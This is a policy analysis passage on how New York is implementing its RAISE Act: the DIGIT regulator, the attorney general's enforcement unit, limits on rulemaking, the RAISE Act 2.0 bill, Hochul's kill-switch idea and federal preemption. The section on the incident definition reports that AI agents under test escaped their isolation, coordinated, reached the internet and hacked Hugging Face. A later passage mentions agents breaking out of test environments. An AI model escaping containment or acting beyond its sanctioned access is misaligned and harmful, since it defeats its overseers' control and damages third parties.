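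DIGIT had only one full-time employee a little over three months before the law took effect. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that department staff who specialise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT within weeks or months. Gilman's experience suits a law that makes companies follow their own plans, but DIGIT will also need people who can judge whether a company's test for biological weapons risk is any good.

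DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers had 52 days from then to register before the deadline of 1 January 2027, although some reports in September had suggested that they would have to register that month. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

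WRFA notes that members of the public can also report suspected critical safety incidents to DIGIT. This gives the state a source of information besides the developers.

### The attorney general's unit

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her Economic Justice Division, to lead it and said she was still hiring staff. The unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in her office and draft policy proposals.

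*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) lists the unit's responsibilities beyond frontier models: digital scams, threats to privacy and, from June 2027, new protections for children who use chatbots. These will probably produce more complaints than the RAISE Act, which applies to a handful of companies and mostly concerns disasters that have not happened.

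The split between the two offices could cause problems. DIGIT receives the incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue over a late or missing one, so DIGIT has to tell James's office about a violation before the company faces a fine.

James had already urged AI workers in September to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The alert partly makes up for the lack of a whistleblower section in New York's law by telling safety staff where to go. But it can't give them new protection against dismissal or make companies set up the internal reporting channel that California requires.

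### What New York could change by rule

New York can diverge from California's law without passing another statute because section 1429 of the new article, as listed by the New York State Senate, gives the regulator authority to make rules. Hochul's announcement in September covered staff and registration, and James's in November covered enforcement. Press accounts of the two announcements mention no proposed rules.

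New York's administrative procedure law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and wait at least 60 days for comments before adopting it. A rule first published after early November could therefore take effect by 1 January only as an emergency measure. Developers will most likely start the year with only the statute to guide them.

DIGIT could most easily write rules that fill gaps in the statute, such as how much detail a safety framework needs or how DIGIT will divide its own costs among the developers. Even a strict rule on detail would make New York's requirements differ from California's only in paperwork.

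A rule that restricted what companies may release would be much easier to challenge than one that only required more information. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down limits on indoor smoking that state health officials had written, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such limits. A developer could cite that case against any rule resembling the deployment ban, which the governor and legislature had deliberately removed.

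### A test of the incident definition

An incident in July showed how little the law might tell the state about a serious failure. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

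The amended law was not yet in force. Accounts of the attack mention no deaths or injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so under that law OpenAI would have to report an identical attack in February 2027 only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its lawyers could argue that the agents had exploited a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. A summary of OpenAI's risk assessments for internal models might mention the attack, but possibly not until three months later.

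The June bill would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition of an incident covered models that acted without a user's request and showed an increased risk of critical harm.

### Hochul's kill switch

Hochul raised the idea of a "kill switch" at the same press conference on 21 September, with James, Bores and Gounardes beside her. Spangler mentions that by then developers' agents had, in several cases, broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Executives of several large AI companies had also called for an industry-wide slowdown that month.

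Hochul proposed less than some of the coverage suggested. The summary line on Spangler's story said the state might require a kill switch, but the story itself said it might investigate one. The Albany reporter Dan Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, wrote that the state could consider the idea next. None of these accounts mentions a bill, a draft or a date. Hochul was also six weeks from an election, when a governor risks very little by promising to look into something.

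The term "kill switch" covers two quite different policies. In Edwards (2026), *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, it means that either the company or the government could turn a model off in an emergency. The company's version is close to a duty in SB 1047. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed a similar duty in a July 2026 bill, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. A government switch would be a much larger step, because an official could stop a product that its maker considered safe.

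A company can already stop a model that runs only on its own computers. The duty would matter more for agents that work across other companies' systems, because stopping them takes planning. It would not help once a model's weights had been stolen or published. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, a switch would help only if someone noticed what the agents were doing in time to use it.

Either version would almost certainly need legislation. DIGIT might be able to make companies explain how they would shut a model down, since that is a request for information. But the amended law doesn't require companies to be able to shut a model down, and a rule imposing that duty would run into the *Boreali* problem.

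Edwards called the September announcement a "significant about-face" for a governor who had weakened the same law nine months earlier. The article understates what the amended law still requires. It says companies now need only provide a warning about unsafe models in their safety plans, but the law requires no such warning and does make large developers follow the plans they publish.

Hochul's new idea can be reconciled with her old complaint that the June bill lacked "adequate specificity", because a duty to be able to stop a model can be quite specific. A regulator could ask a company to demonstrate a shutdown within ten minutes, whereas nobody could demonstrate that a risk was reasonable. The vagueness would return if the law also said when someone had to shut a model down, because it would then have to define an emergency.

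Newsom had recently made proposals that included kill switches, so Hochul was again considering a policy that California was considering too. If both states adopted similarly worded kill-switch rules, their laws would become stricter and stay aligned.

Hochul's other decisions that year suggest that she preferred narrow rules to broad ones. On 28 October she signed a law, sponsored in the Assembly by Bores, that forbids chatbots to encourage suicide or self-harm and restricts companion features for users under 18. On 20 November she vetoed a bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users that their answers might be wrong. The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against it. Hochul objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that she said could raise constitutional problems (Campbell, 2026, *NY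 Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

In November, Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which Chip Dispatch reports has $55 million in funding. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026), its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or produce dangerous results. The centre could give DIGIT technical help that its own small staff can't provide.

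### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a successor bill, the RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731), at the end of October. It would bring back, in new forms, most of the main provisions the sponsors lost in 2025. The table draws on StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) and, for the penalties, BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

| Lost in 2025 | Amended law | RAISE Act 2.0 |
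|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | none | independent examiners licensed by the state |
| Coverage based on spending | revenue above $500 million | over $1 billion spent on frontier models in three years |
| Deployment ban, backed by court orders | none | attorney general may ask a court to restrict deployment in New York |
| Reports of increased risk before any harm | only for dangerous deception by a model | significant increases in risk, within 72 hours |
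| Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | up to $1 million, then $3 million | up to $1 million a day, then $3 million a day |

Daily fines would make it more expensive for a company to delay. After ten days, a first violation would cost as much as the maximum under the June bill, and after a month, three times that maximum.

The spending test is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. But its threshold is ten times the one in the June bill, so the $150 million laboratory from the earlier examples would still be exempt.

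Other provisions go beyond anything in the June bill. Developers would have to assess their risks every 90 days and report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, including whether they were using models to speed up the development of later models. DIGIT could limit the computing power a company used for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

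Ben Snyder, director of state policy at Encode, told StateScoop that the provision for licensed examiners was among the most important. He said regulators mostly know what companies choose to disclose or what employees reveal, sometimes sacrificing their careers to do so. He also said that outside researchers who looked into the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to company information. His argument is strong because the amended law relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. It is harder to say whether there are enough qualified examiners who don't depend on the same few companies for work.

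The power to limit computing would be the hardest to defend in court. If New York limited a training run in a Texan data centre, the developer could argue that one state may not control activity in another. That argument would be weaker against an order not to offer a model to New Yorkers, which concerns business in New York. The bill also leaves officials to decide when an increase in risk is "significant", which invites the objection Hochul made to the June bill, but this time a specialist regulator could define the word before anyone went to court.

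In early November, S10731 was in the Senate Rules Committee. It will expire on 31 December 2026, when New York's two-year legislative term ends. Unless it becomes law before then, which would take a special effort, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January under a new number. If it passes, the governor can again demand chapter amendments before signing.

Besides Gounardes's bill, there was a new one called the TERMINATOR Act, which Clark listed in September among proposals that would build on the state's AI safeguards in several significant ways.

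### Sharing reports with other states

In September, Narayan suggested in the legal publication Lawfare that DIGIT could give other states the confidential safety reports New York will soon collect. It could do so without new legislation, through a platform that financial regulators already use. The aim is to let states learn about the dangers of models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have.

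The proposal takes advantage of New York's decision to put DIGIT inside a financial regulator. Banks and lenders operate in many states, so their supervisors are used to exchanging confidential records. The amended law also lets DIGIT share incident reports and risk assessments with other government authorities, so a state without its own frontier AI law could receive warnings that it had no power to demand.

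Sharing reports would make differences between state laws matter less. For example, California's 15-day deadline would be less of a handicap if the state also received the reports that companies send to New York within 72 hours. The main difficulty is keeping the reports secret, because they may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, and each extra recipient could leak them. Companies might also write less candidly if they expected many states to read their reports.

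### Whether SB 53 became a ceiling

Illinois's law, SB 315, starts in 2027 and follows the same pattern as California's and New York's. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois's choice suggests that SB 53 has become the usual model for such laws. It is weaker evidence that states will go no further than SB 53, since New York began with the same model and still added a shorter deadline and a regulator.

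California's own plans are better evidence that SB 53 is not a ceiling. Besides Newsom's interest in kill switches, the state wanted mandatory audits of AI systems by October 2026, although lawmakers were still learning what such auditors do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If California adopts audits first, New York's licensed examiners could become a way to catch up. Aligning with California, which was an argument for a weaker law in 2025, would then be an argument for a stricter one.

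### The threat from Washington

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides New York's law. Roll Call reported in June that a draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte would suspend state AI laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 4 December, the three main proposals in Congress, including a revised bill from Trahan, would all have left stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

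A lawsuit is the more immediate risk. Trump's executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House official told Spangler in September that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". No case against the RAISE Act appears in Spangler's account or in EconoTimes' report on enforcement in November. A company could sue before being fined, because federal courts can hear a challenge from anyone facing a credible threat of enforcement. A large developer could probably show such a threat already, given the 1 January registration deadline and the new unit in the attorney general's office.
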